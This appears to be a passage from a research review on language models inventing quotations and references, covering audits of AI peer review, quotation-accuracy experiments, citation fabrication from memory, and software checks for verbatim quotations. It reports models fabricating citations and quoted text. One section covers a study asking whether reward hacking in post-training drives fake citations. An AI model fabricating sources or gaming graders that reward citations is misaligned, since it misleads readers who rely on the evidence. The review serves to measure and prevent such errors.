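| GPT-5.2 | "I doubt AI run the model." | Possibly a false claim to have run code |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | "I could not observe the discrepancies pointed out by the reviewer." | Unclear |

Only the first is clearly about a false quotation. GPT-5.2 may have invented "CuTe", but the models worked from a text conversion of each manuscript, and the prompt included a warning that the conversion might contain recognition errors. "CuTe" could be a chemical name garbled in the conversion, in which case it would be in the model's input but not in the paper. Searching the converted file would show whether the term was there.

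Other categories also contain possible inventions. In one of the 37 comments on false absence, a scientist objected that Gemini's review mentioned equations the paper does not explicitly state, which sounds more like fabrication than false absence. In the category for vague or wordy reviews, a scientist wrote that GPT-5.2 "halucinated the most" of the three models on that paper, but gave no example. Altogether, the comments contain one clear misquotation and perhaps five other possible inventions.

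These numbers can't be turned into rates. Commenting was optional, so a scientist who spotted an invented quotation could mark the criticism as incorrect without explaining why. The form had no question about whether the quoted words were in the paper. It had one about whether the evidence was sufficient, but only for criticisms that the scientist had already rated correct and worth keeping.

A smaller study did check responses sentence by sentence, and it found more invented quotations. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested tools that journalists might use to search a large set of documents. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves and cites passages, five questions ranging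 from very broad to very specific. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded, though ChatGPT could take at most 100. One of the researchers checked all 40 responses.

Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) had at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, but each tool gave only 10 or 15 responses, so the difference could be due to chance. Faulty responses tended to contain several false statements, and those from Gemini averaged four. The averages for the three tools imply about 36 false statements in total.

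Most of the errors were overconfident interpretations. A tool would describe an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated this, or present a senator's opinion as fact. ChatGPT described the possible ban as a response to Chinese policy, an idea that did not appear in the document it cited.

Hagar and colleagues conclude that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations". That fits their finding that the tools rarely made up people, organisations or numbers. But they report that several of the hallucinations contained fabricated quotations. They don't say how many. Even three out of 36 would be 8%, which is significant for a journalist who plans to print the words. They describe their results as a guide to the types of error, not as precise rates, because they covered a single topic. The tools also date from mid-2025.

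### Invented references

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, looked for another kind of invention, references to publications that do not exist. In their pilot for AAAI-26, a large AI conference, all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one labelled AI review alongside the human ones. GPT-5 examined five aspects of each paper, drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. In early tests the model had misread equations and tables in the PDFs, so the team also gave it a text version of each paper.

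The team picked 100 reviews at random and ran their 1,356 citations through GPTZero, a commercial checking service. The service accepted 1,346, marked eight as uncertain and labelled two as fake. The researchers checked the last ten by hand and found that all eight uncertain citations were real. Of the two labelled fake, one was a real technical manual, which the service isn't designed to recognise, and the other was a real paper cited with the wrong venue.

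The check found no invented publications among 1,356 citations. If the service missed none and the citations were independent, the true rate is probably below 1 in 450. However, nobody looked up the 1,346 citations the service accepted. The model could also search the web for related work, so it had less need to cite from memory than the chatbot in *Mata v. Avianca*.

The check did not cover quotations from the reviewed paper or references to its sections and tables. The model also compared its own draft with the paper, which might have caught some of these errors. A second model later screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language, but it did not have the papers, so it could not have detected an invented quotation.

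Biswas and colleagues also surveyed authors and conference reviewers and received 5,834 responses, about 2,000 of them on AI reviews. Respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews on a five-point scale for identifying technical errors. They also rated the AI reviews 0.22 points more likely to contain technical errors. In 320 written comments, "Factual Errors and Misreadings" was among the five most common complaints about the pilot. None of the five was specifically about invented text, but someone who found a made-up quotation might well have called it a factual error.

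### False criticisms of unaltered papers

Many tests of AI reviewers plant errors in papers and count how many the reviewer finds. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) does this with 100 errors in psychology papers and acknowledges that the method does not measure false positives. A reviewer could invent a dozen faults in every paper without lowering its score.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested unaltered papers as well. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the models' training data ended, and made three altered copies of each. The copies contained 357 planted errors in total, ranging from subtle to blatant. Twelve systems reviewed the papers. The team's own system, Skepthical, did best on astrophysics, finding 70.6% of the errors. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best on machine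 learning, finding 81.1%. Two small models trained specifically on reviewing found less than 3% in either field.

To measure false positives, the team had GPT-4.1 pick out the definite criticisms in each review of an unaltered paper, leaving out tentative ones. Even an unaltered paper can have real mistakes, so the team then checked these criticisms, using software for claims about arithmetic and algebra and panels of models with the relevant PDFs for the rest. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and criticisms of the mathematics were the main source of false positives.

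Models made most of the judgements in this benchmark, and a person checked the process on only one paper, so it is not an expert audit in the strict sense. Its rate can't be compared directly with the 15% from Kim and colleagues, because their scientists also rejected tentative and unclear points.

The results also don't show how many of the false positives were inventions. Zubeldia and colleagues sort them by subject: citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues. A false criticism of an equation could come from a model misreading it, making an algebra mistake, or describing an equation that is not in the paper. Before the software tests the numbers in a criticism, a model confirms that they appear in the paper, which is the closest thing to a test for invention.

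### What expert readers may overlook

Across the audits, people generally noticed misread or overlooked passages more often than invented ones. Of the comments Kim and colleagues collected, 47 are in categories for overlooked text or misread figures and tables, and five are in the category for false quotations. Hagar and colleagues found mostly unsupported interpretation, and Biswas and colleagues found no invented publications. But much of the evidence from the scientists concerns false claims that something is missing from a document, which are different from misreadings, and the planted-error benchmark can't distinguish either kind of error from invention. None of the audits gives a reliable ratio of misread or overlooked passages to invented ones.

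Experts also notice some errors more easily than others. A scientist who knows the paper will probably object when a reviewer wrongly says that it lacks a calibration. An invented quotation that matches the paper's argument is much easier to accept, as Ehrlich found with legal briefs. To catch it, the scientist would have to search the paper for the words, and the 469 hours came to only about seven minutes per rating, including the time to read the paper.

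Some of the scientists said they had not checked certain criticisms. One had not looked at the code that a criticism was about. Another declined to "go down the rabbit hole" of GPT-5.2's complaints about outside software. A third had not run the program in which Gemini reported a mistake, and assumed that the authors had not made it. The models had been told to quote code and other publications as well as the manuscript, and the scientists probably checked the quotations from code and other publications even less.

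Readers can also make the opposite mistake of accusing a reviewer of inventing words that are in the paper. *HalluPeer* (2026) ran an automatic detector on 13,803 human reviews from NeurIPS 2024 and inspected 200 of the passages the detector flagged. Some were false alarms in which the reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the submitted paper. A text search of the paper would have shown that the quoted words were there.

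Experts can also miss false absences if they have forgotten the relevant passage or never read the supplement. Still, invented quotations are probably undercounted more, because the scientists had to judge the substance of each criticism and nobody asked them to check the wording. Kim and colleagues have released their data, and the manuscripts are public, so someone could now easily check the quotations in all the AI reviews word for word.

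## Experiments on how accurately models quote and cite

Researchers have checked models' answers word for word in experiments. In an experiment, unlike in most published incidents, the researcher knows which text each model received and can change the instructions or the document to see the effect.

### Quoting from supplied text

The clinical test by Zhang and colleagues is the most detailed of these. GPT-4o mini wrote its 222 questions from the four American guidelines, which cover heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A retrieval step chose the relevant guideline sections once for each question, so all fourteen models received the same ones. The prompt told the models to answer in two or three sentences from those sections alone and to attach a short, exact quotation to every claim. It also supplied a sentence to use if the sections held no answer.

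Each claim then went through three checks: whether a quotation followed it, whether the quoted words were in the cited section, and whether the quotation supported every point in the claim. The table gives results for nine of the models. The first column of figures shows shares of quotations, and the others show shares of claims.

| Model | Quotations that passed the wording check | Claims with a passing quotation | Claims that their quotations fully support | Supported claims after a further search |
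|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.2% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 78.8% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
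| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

All 1,065 quotations that Claude Opus 5 wrote passed the wording check. Eleven of the fourteen models attached an accurate quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The other three, at the bottom of the table, are all small models, though GPT-5 mini is also small and did as well as the large ones.

Choosing a quotation that supports the whole claim was much harder, and Opus 5 did so for only 37.1% of its claims. The rest could still be true, because the judging model was given only the question, the claim and its quotation, and a true claim failed if the quotation left out any part of it. Of Opus 5's claims with an accurate quotation, 401 were not fully supported by it. Almost 350 of these included a detail that the quotation didn't mention. The others overstated the quotation, usually by making a recommendation stronger than it was in the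 guideline.

To see whether the extra details came from the guidelines, the researchers had a model search the sections for a passage that supported the whole claim. Software then confirmed that the passage was there. The search succeeded for 316 of Opus 5's claims, which raises the share of its claims with support to 85.1%. It failed for 29, or about 4% of all Opus 5's claims. Those 29 are the most likely to contain invented details, although some details may be true facts that Opus 5 learned in training, and the search may have missed some passages.

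The gap is partly due to the original prompt, which asked for a "short" quotation. When the researchers asked instead for one that supported every point in the claim, Opus 5's share rose from 37.1% to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's from 75.6% to 88.2%. Opus 5 also writes longer sentences, which contain more to support, but it scored below GPT-5.4 on short sentences too.

### What the failed quotations looked like

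Zhang and colleagues found that almost a third of Haiku 4.5's quotations failed the wording check. Only 44.8% matched the guideline character for character. Another 23.9% also passed, as they differed only in such things as capital letters, dashes, spacing or the guideline's own reference numbers. The failures could be changed words, invented sentences, or real sentences from a section other than the one cited. The paper's printed examples of bad answers show missing or badly placed citations, not misworded quotations.

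*VetScore* (2026) studied six models that answered veterinary questions with excerpts from their sources. Only 42% of Mistral Small 4's excerpts matched the source exactly. A classifier based on Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the unmatched excerpts into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases, and full or partial fabrications. Most were formatting differences or paraphrases, but the split is approximate because the classifier was right 89% of the time.

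A typical failed quotation in that study was therefore a misquotation or a harmless change of format, not an invented sentence. Invented locators were even rarer. Mistral Small had the highest rate of citations to nonexistent sources, at 2%. Models in this test could copy the sources' identifiers, which is easier than working out the section number of a clause in a badly extracted contract.

### What happens without an instruction to copy exactly

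In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) tested models on turning interviews with parents into education plans for children with special needs. They wanted a small model that could run offline in a school. The output had to list each of the parent's concerns with a quotation, in a field called "raw_quote". Software ignored spaces and counted a quotation as exact if it appeared in the transcript.

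On ten synthetic interviews, the four general models differed widely:

| Model | Exact quotations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

The instructions asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but did not require exact copying. GPT-5.4 and Gemini may have tidied up spoken language as a human note-taker would. Punctuation explains some of the mismatches, since both models' match rates rise to 59.4% when the software ignores it. GPT-5.4 had written the interviews, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to explain the mismatches.

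The model listed as GPT-5.4 has a pass rate of 97.4% in the clinical test and 46.9% here. The instruction to copy exactly may explain some of the difference, but the language, type of document and matching rules also changed. Testing one model on the same transcripts with and without that instruction would isolate its effect. Until someone does this, the range from 41% to 95% shows how the models responded to a loose request and should not be used to rank how well they can copy.

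Chen and Ou greatly increased a model's rate of exact quotation without changing the instruction. They further trained Breeze-7B, a small model for Traditional Chinese, on 582 examples that followed a convention of exact quotation. The rate rose from 25.0% to 81.0%, and to 87.5% when they removed software that forced the output into a set format. The counts are small (7 of 28 quotations were exact before training), but the trained model's rate stayed between 87% and 89% on 55 other interviews.

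Since some models do not copy exactly by default, the practical lesson is to ask for exact copying and then check for it.

### Citing from memory

Models do far worse when they have to cite sources from what they learned in training. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 69 passages from published biomedical papers, with one reference removed from each. The models had to fill the gap without web search. Software searched four bibliographic indexes for each title the models gave, and a person reviewed every likely match. A reference counted as fabricated if no indexed paper had its title.

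Of all 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. The share ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model that never gave a verifiable reference. The five models released in 2026 did better than the full set, but 35.3% of their responses were still fabricated.

Opus 4.8's low figure depends on how one counts refusals. It declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, and 13.0% of its references were fabricated. Opus 4.8 therefore gave users fewer false references, but each reference it gave was more likely to be false than one from Sonnet 4.5.

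Many references that passed were partly invented. Among those with a real title and a working identifier, only 51.7% had the right authors. The usual error was a correct first author followed by made-up co-authors. Other responses paired a real title with the wrong locator. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and the heart but the database number of a paper on orthodontics.

The experiment also tested whether models were repeating false references already in circulation. Fifty of the 69 removed references were fabrications that Topaz and colleagues had found in published papers. The models' answers for those passages bore little resemblance to the published fabrications, so the models were generally producing new ones.

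### Why the two settings need separate rates

An average of the two figures would not describe either task, because the experiments measured different tasks in different units. Zhang and colleagues counted quotations from a supplied document and marked one as wrong if even a single word was changed. Topaz and colleagues tested citing from memory and counted whole responses, and they did not treat a reference with four invented co-authors as a fabrication.

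A combined rate would also depend on the mix of citations in the review. Suppose a model gets 1% of its quotations from a supplied contract wrong and invents 35% of the references it cites from memory. Its expected error rate would be 1% in a review that only quotes the contract, but 18% in a review with equal numbers of contract quotations and references to outside law. A user who knows only the combined rate would trust the outside references too much and the contract quotations too little.

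Real reviews often combine quotations from the document with citations from memory. A model reviewing a contract may quote a clause correctly, then cite a statute from memory to argue that the clause is invalid. The quotation and the statute citation should go through different checks, and accurate quotations are no evidence that the citation is correct.

### Questions about content that the document lacks

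The questions in quotation tests are mostly about material that is in the source. But a user might ask what Appendix C requires when the document has no Appendix C, and the only correct answer then is that the appendix does not exist.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured a related problem, how often models fabricate answers to questions about entities that do not exist. It tested them with contexts of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens (roughly 24,000, 96,000 and 150,000 English words). For each model and length, it reports the lowest fabrication rate across all hardware and temperatures tested (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token), so ordinary use would probably produce higher rates.

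At 32,000 tokens, the best of 35 models, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the questions. The next best, GLM 4.5 Air, fabricated answers to 3.37%, and only seven models were below 10%. At 128,000 tokens, five of 26 models were below 10%. At 200,000 tokens, no model was below 10%, and the best, Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, fabricated answers to 10.25% of the questions.

The study identifies length as the strongest driver of fabrication, and most models did get worse as the text grew. The counts of models below 10% are weaker evidence of this than they look, because the share barely changed between the two shorter lengths (seven of 35, or 20%, and five of 26, or 19%) and the group of models also changed. Comparing each model with itself across lengths is more informative. The size of the increase varied greatly between models, and three of them (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Granite 4.0 H Small)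 fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000.

Even at the shortest length tested, which is longer than many documents, such as a typical research paper, 28 of the 35 models fabricated at least a tenth of their answers. Splitting a contract into smaller pieces may help, but it would not have solved the problem for most of these models.

A missing appendix might be easier for a model to handle than a missing entity, because headings or a table of contents can show that the appendix does not exist. A simple experiment could test this by asking about Appendix C in pairs of documents that differ only in whether they have one. *ResearchQA* (2026), a set of questions about scientific papers, has a suitable design. Some of its questions contain a false premise or concern a topic that the paper does not address, and the model is scored on whether it declines to answer them. *ResearchQA* also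 tests whether the passages a model cites occur in the paper, so it could show whether invented answers come with invented quotations.

### Copying errors and missing text as causes

Copying errors explain some false quotations. In the clinical test, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini had the same guideline sections as Opus 5, so they misquoted text that was in their context. The larger models' near-perfect scores show that generating a quotation token by token does not make errors inevitable. Copying errors are a good explanation for a sentence with a few changed words but a poor one for an appendix that resembles nothing in the document.

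Individual cases, such as Willison's test with blank pages, strongly support missing or truncated input as a cause of false quotations, but controlled experiments provide less support. Zhang and colleagues' retrieval step could provide a test. In their trials, the retrieval model found the section behind a question about 92% of the time, which suggests that for some questions the models had to answer without that section. Comparing the answers to those questions with the rest would show how often a missing section leads to a false quotation instead of a statement that the text has no answer.

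Models do not always invent missing information. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a word problem in which someone called Jones sells goods at an unstated price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model answered that it could not determine it. When the question instead began with a made-up price of $3 each, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

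### Questions that presuppose an answer

Using the $3 in the Jones problem is reasonable if the question is read as a hypothetical. But in other examples from the same study, models attributed the made-up premise to the source. One answer about a passage on the Normans began "The passage states" and then quoted a figure of 24 charters a year, fabricating a claim about the passage from a number in the user's question. Something similar could happen when a lawyer asks a model to summarise "the 30-day notice requirement in Section 9" of a contract that has no such requirement.

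*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) measured how often a model accepts a false premise when it has no document. It tested a small model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions that assumed something false, such as that a made-up entity exists. The model invented an answer to 69.1% of them. It wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions that it could answer, so trouble following the format or reluctance to answer does not explain the result. The rate of invented answers was 42.7 percentage points lower for a comparable Gemma model and 56.4 points lower for a Llama model, so accepting false premises is far from universal even among small models.

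A request to verify something can carry a presupposition too. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), GPT-5 checked legal citations and sometimes asserted that a cited page contained words that were not on it.

The Jones example is fairly good evidence that presuppositions matter, because it changes only the premise of the problem. It also suggests an easy precaution, which is to ask "Does this contract have a notice requirement, and if so where?" rather than "What does the notice requirement say?", which assumes the contract has one.

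### Training that rewards answers which look supported

Kalai and colleagues argue that training rewards guessing, and a more specific version of their argument applies to citations. If the people or programs that grade a model's answers during training prefer answers with sources but do not check the sources, a fake citation raises the score as much as a real one. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure.

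Naboulsi (2026) tested this in a preregistered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, whose hypotheses and analysis plan were recorded before any model answered a question. It compares versions of the same models from successive stages of training. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. In *post-training*, developers fine-tune it on example answers and then adjust it further towards answers that score well. The main analysis used twelve versions from three families, built on Llama 3.1 (in two sizes) and OLMo 2.

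The models answered 900 questions about American federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions had well-known sources and a third had real but obscure ones. The rest had no correct source, because Naboulsi had made up the thing they asked about and confirmed that nothing similar was in the databases. Each question came with four different prompts:

- the question alone;
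- a request for at least two academic citations;
- a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation;
- a request for a long answer, with no mention of sources.

The experiment produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Software looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search checked those the software could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation.

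Asking for citations had the largest effect. It raised the share of fabricated answers from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. The extra room for citations in longer answers does not explain this result, because asking post-trained models for citations produced 28.4 points more fabrication than asking them for a long answer.

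The fall in base models is weak evidence about their honesty, because they seldom cited anything. Only 5.3% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation. When Naboulsi added three more models, the contrast shrank slightly, to 41.5 points. One of the three, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved much like a post-trained model, rising from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi does not know why it differed from the other base models.

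Another failed prediction was that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions with real but obscure sources. Naboulsi reasoned that if reward for fake citations is the cause, the incentive to fabricate should be strongest on these questions, because a model is unlikely to remember the right answer. Fabrication on them rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last stage, but it rose about as much on questions with well-known sources. The twelve-model study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so this result alone was weak evidence against the prediction. With fifteen models the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

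The timing of the rise also fits the hypothesis poorly. Most of the rise had happened by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers and its own answers receive no score. A model could learn from those examples to add citations without being rewarded for fake ones.

Naboulsi also built a simple grader that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, such as number and format, without checking whether the citations existed. It rated the post-trained model's answer above the base model's 85.8% of the time. Almost all of this advantage came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the figure fell to 51.6%, close to chance. A grader that doesn't check whether citations exist would therefore reward a model for citing more, but Naboulsi did not examine the graders that developers used.

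In a further experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple classifier to separate fabricated citations from real ones using the internal activations of one of the smaller models, the numbers it computes while producing text. The classifier scored 0.886 on questions not used in its training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. The activations therefore contain information about which citations are fake, which could help detect them, but this does not establish that the model "knows" it is inventing them.

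All of these rates come from an imperfect automatic process. Naboulsi, the only labeller, checked it against 150 hand-labelled citations. It found 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of those it called fabricated were fabricated. The differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute percentages because they held in all three subject areas and under an alternative analysis that Naboulsi had fixed in advance. That analysis gave smaller figures, however.

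Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary instruction-following could explain the main result just as well. Post-trained models do what the user asks more reliably than base models, and a model that tries to supply two citations without access to sources will often make them up. Separating the explanations would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes with it.

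The study covers citations from memory by open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, so its rates do not apply to a current commercial model with a contract in its context. Zhang and colleagues' prompt also demanded a citation for every claim, and most of their models responded with real quotations. Together, the two studies suggest that asking for citations leads a model to invent them mainly when it has no text to copy. If so, a prompt such as "support each point with a quotation" would be fairly safe when the model has received the full document, and risky when the extraction has lost some of the pages. However, the two studies used different models, and a direct test would make the same request of one model with and without the source.

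## Checking a quotation against its source

Anyone who has the document can check a quotation against it without trusting a model. Checking many quotations takes some care, because a real quotation can differ slightly from the extracted text, and a false one can consist entirely of phrases from the document.

### The verbatim check, step by step

A program can run the check like this:

1. **Extract the text.** Convert the document to plain text and keep track of the page numbers.
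2. **List the parts.** Record the number, title, start and end of every section and appendix. If the citation names a part that is not on the list, report that and carry on.
3. **Normalise.** Make a second copy of the text with one kind of dash, one kind of quotation mark, single spaces and no capitals. Treat the quotation the same way.
4. **Search.** Look for the quotation in the original text and then, if that fails, in the normalised copy. Search the whole document, not just the cited section.
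5. **Split at ellipses.** Search for the words on each side of an ellipsis separately. The pieces must be in the right order and close together.
6. **Compare the place.** Check whether the match is in the section or on the page that the citation gives.

For the second step, Zhang and colleagues split each medical guideline into one text file per section, following its table of contents. Their normalisation also removed the guideline's reference numbers, list bullets and table markup. Without normalisation, 6.0% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's quotations would have failed because of such details. Chen and Ou deleted all spaces, which suits Chinese because it is written without spaces between words.

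Normalising can also hide real differences. In many contracts, "Services" is a defined term and "services" is not, so the program should report whether a match was exact or depended on normalisation.

Some systems add a fuzzy search, which looks for the most similar passage instead of an identical one. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a paper on summarising several documents at once, uses one when the exact search fails. Its software then maps the match back to its position in the original text, so that a reader can see the source's own wording. The software works out the positions because the prompt forbids the model to report them.

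A fuzzy search is good for finding the sentence that a misquotation altered, but a high similarity score is a poor reason to accept the quotation. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how original research papers are, calculates similarity by doubling the number of matching tokens and dividing by the combined length of the two texts. Deleting "not" from the made-up policy's 12-word sentence, "Managers may not export customer records without approval from the compliance team", leaves 11 matching words and a combined length of 23, so the similarity is 22/23, or 0.96. *OpenNovelty* accepts a quotation when its confidence score is above 0.6. With a similarity threshold anywhere near that, a quotation that reverses the rule would pass.

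*OpenNovelty* usefully halves the confidence score when the matching pieces lie far apart. If the score cannot exceed 1, a halved score is at most 0.5, and scattered pieces always fail.

### An invented quotation and a spliced one

Suppose a review of the policy cites Appendix C for the words "late deletion of customer records incurs a fine". The list of parts has Sections 1 to 6 and Appendix A, so there is no Appendix C. The search doesn't find the words anywhere in the policy, and the longest phrase they share with its key sentences is "customer records", so the quotation is fabricated too.

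Now suppose the review cites Section 4 for this:

"Managers may not export customer records within 90 days of account closure."

The full sentence does not appear in the policy either, but its first six words are in Section 4 and its last six are in Section 3. The policy has no 90-day ban on exports. The quotation is a *splice*, a misquotation that joins separate pieces of real text without marking the gap. Adding an ellipsis at the join would not make it accurate, because the words from Section 4 would still come before those from Section 3.

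Checking the order of the pieces does not catch every splice. In "The company deletes customer records ... without approval from the compliance team", the pieces are in the right order but come from neighbouring sections. Requiring both pieces to come from the same section would catch this splice, while a loose limit on the distance between them might not.

Splices are common in at least one real system. Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026), in *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, collected evidence from websites about which hospitals use which software. They kept a claim only if a supporting quotation appeared on the page as one unbroken passage. GPT-6 Luna, the model that extracted the claims, was instructed to copy such a passage but spliced about one quotation in eleven. The rate was 6% when the model reported a single claim and 15% when it reported four to seven. Asking for fewer findings at a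 time may therefore help, though pages with many claims may also have layouts that make splicing more likely.

Their software repairs many splices. If at least 75% of a quotation's characters match the page, but not in one continuous passage, the software replaces the quotation with the page's own text from the first matching piece to the last. A model then checks the claim against the whole page, because the restored words can change the meaning, as "not" would in the policy.

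### When a real quotation fails

Many false alarms come from the text extraction. If a line of the PDF ends in "compli-" and the next begins with "ance", the extracted text may contain "compli- ance", and a search for "compliance" will miss it. Removing hyphens and spaces from both the quotation and the extracted text fixes this. A page number or footer can also end up in the middle of a sentence that runs over a page break. Tables are harder, because the extraction may read down the columns when the model quoted across a row.

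Scanning errors can change words in a source, and speech recognition can leave words out. *TimeStampEval* (2025) tried to match quotations from official records to machine transcripts of the speeches. Exact search failed because the transcripts lacked some words, had different punctuation and broke the text in different places.

A lawyer who starts a quotation in the middle of a source's sentence may write "[I]t is the duty of the courts", with brackets to show the changed letter. A program that does not remove the brackets will flag this as a misquotation.

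Before treating a failed search as evidence of fabrication, the checker can type a sentence from the same page by hand and search for it. If that search also fails, the text extraction is at fault.

### When a misleading quotation passes

A verbatim check cannot establish whether a real sentence supports the claim it is cited for. Duran and colleagues found a vendor's website that used the same one-sentence testimonial, from the same practice administrator, on several pages about different companies. The quotation is exact on every page, but it can hardly be evidence about all the companies. When the researchers asked a model whether each page showed that company using the product, the model answered yes for three pages and no for a fourth.

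The evidence from medical guidelines in the previous section also suggests that an exact quotation may not fully support a claim, since Claude Opus 5 quoted perfectly but fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. An exact quotation can also be out of date. Duran and colleagues note that it shows what a page contained when their software retrieved it, and the hospital may since have stopped using the product.

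### Letting software do the copying

A developer can have the model choose a passage and have software insert the text, instead of checking the model's copy afterwards. *Deterministic quoting*, by a developer who publishes as mattyyeung, describes a system that displays such passages on a blue background. An ordinary database lookup supplies them, so their text never passes through a language model. The model still writes the surrounding prose, which can contain inventions, and it can also choose an irrelevant passage.

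Anthropic sells a version of this for Claude. The software divides the documents into sentences and gives them to the model with the user's question. The model can cite one sentence or several consecutive ones, and the reply locates them by page number in a PDF or character position in plain text. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software extracts the cited text, and the citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents.

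If the feature works as described, the model cannot drop "not" from a cited sentence or join halves of two sentences. But the guarantee covers only the cited text, so the model could still write "Appendix C sets fines" in its own prose and cite a real sentence about something else.

*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead restricts the model, while it is quoting, to tokens that continue an unbroken passage in the source. After "Managers may" in the policy, the only permitted next word would be "not". According to the paper, systems without such a restriction can imitate the format of a citation while inventing the quoted words.

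Training a model to quote is weaker than either method. In *Verifiable by Design* (2024), Zhang, Marone and colleagues trained Llama 2 to prefer answers that reuse text from Wikipedia. The share of 25-character strings in its answers that also occur in Wikipedia rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. This makes answers easier to verify but guarantees nothing about any particular sentence. The measure also counts strings from anywhere in Wikipedia, so it would not reliably catch a quotation spliced from separate passages.

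None of these methods ensures that the model picks the right source. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 find 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". It did this in three separate experiments, with three setups in each:

| Setup | Perfect entry | Incomplete entry | Wrong details | Wrong paper | Not found |
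|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 28.2% | 16.4% | 6.7% | 18.6% | 30.1% |
| Database search, model writes the entry | 47.1% | 36.5% | 0% | 15.1% | 1.3% |
| Database search, software copies the entry | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes changed unfamiliar names to more common ones or made up page numbers. Access to the database ended those errors, even when the model wrote the entries itself. Having software copy the entries fixed a different problem, missing details such as page numbers. Neither change did much to reduce entries for the wrong paper. Szeider attributes these to descriptions that fit more than one paper.

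Similarly, a model that would have invented a quotation may, under these restrictions, have to choose a real but irrelevant one. This is still an improvement, because a reader can see the mismatch by comparing the quotation with the claim. But a search can no longer catch the error, so someone has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system that answers questions with passages taken from research papers, reflects this need for judgement. Its developers put most of their effort into choosing the passages, and marked up 100 pairs of questions and text by hand to test that choice.

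### Citations and receipts

Sánchez, whose session with Claude Fable 5 produced three false claims about a paper's design, distinguishes a citation from a *receipt*. A citation is "a pointer the model asserts". A receipt is a pointer that a third party can verify against a frozen file, a saved copy that nobody has changed since. The receipt shows which evidence an answer rests on, but not why the model gave that answer.

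"Section 4" is a citation to the policy. A receipt would add the exact words, their position and a way to identify the file, such as a hash (a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does). Comparing hashes would show whether the reviewer and the person checking had the same version. Duran and colleagues keep much of this for every claim: the quotation, the page's address, the retrieval time, the prompt version and a saved copy of the page.

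Sánchez adds two conditions. The reader must be able to open the cited document and run the software that produced the receipt. A bank's auditors, for example, cannot use a tool whose licence forbids commercial use.

Sánchez's own account of the Fable 5 incident does not meet the first condition for most readers, because they cannot see the transcript. The condition is easier to meet in a contract review, because everyone involved usually has the contract.

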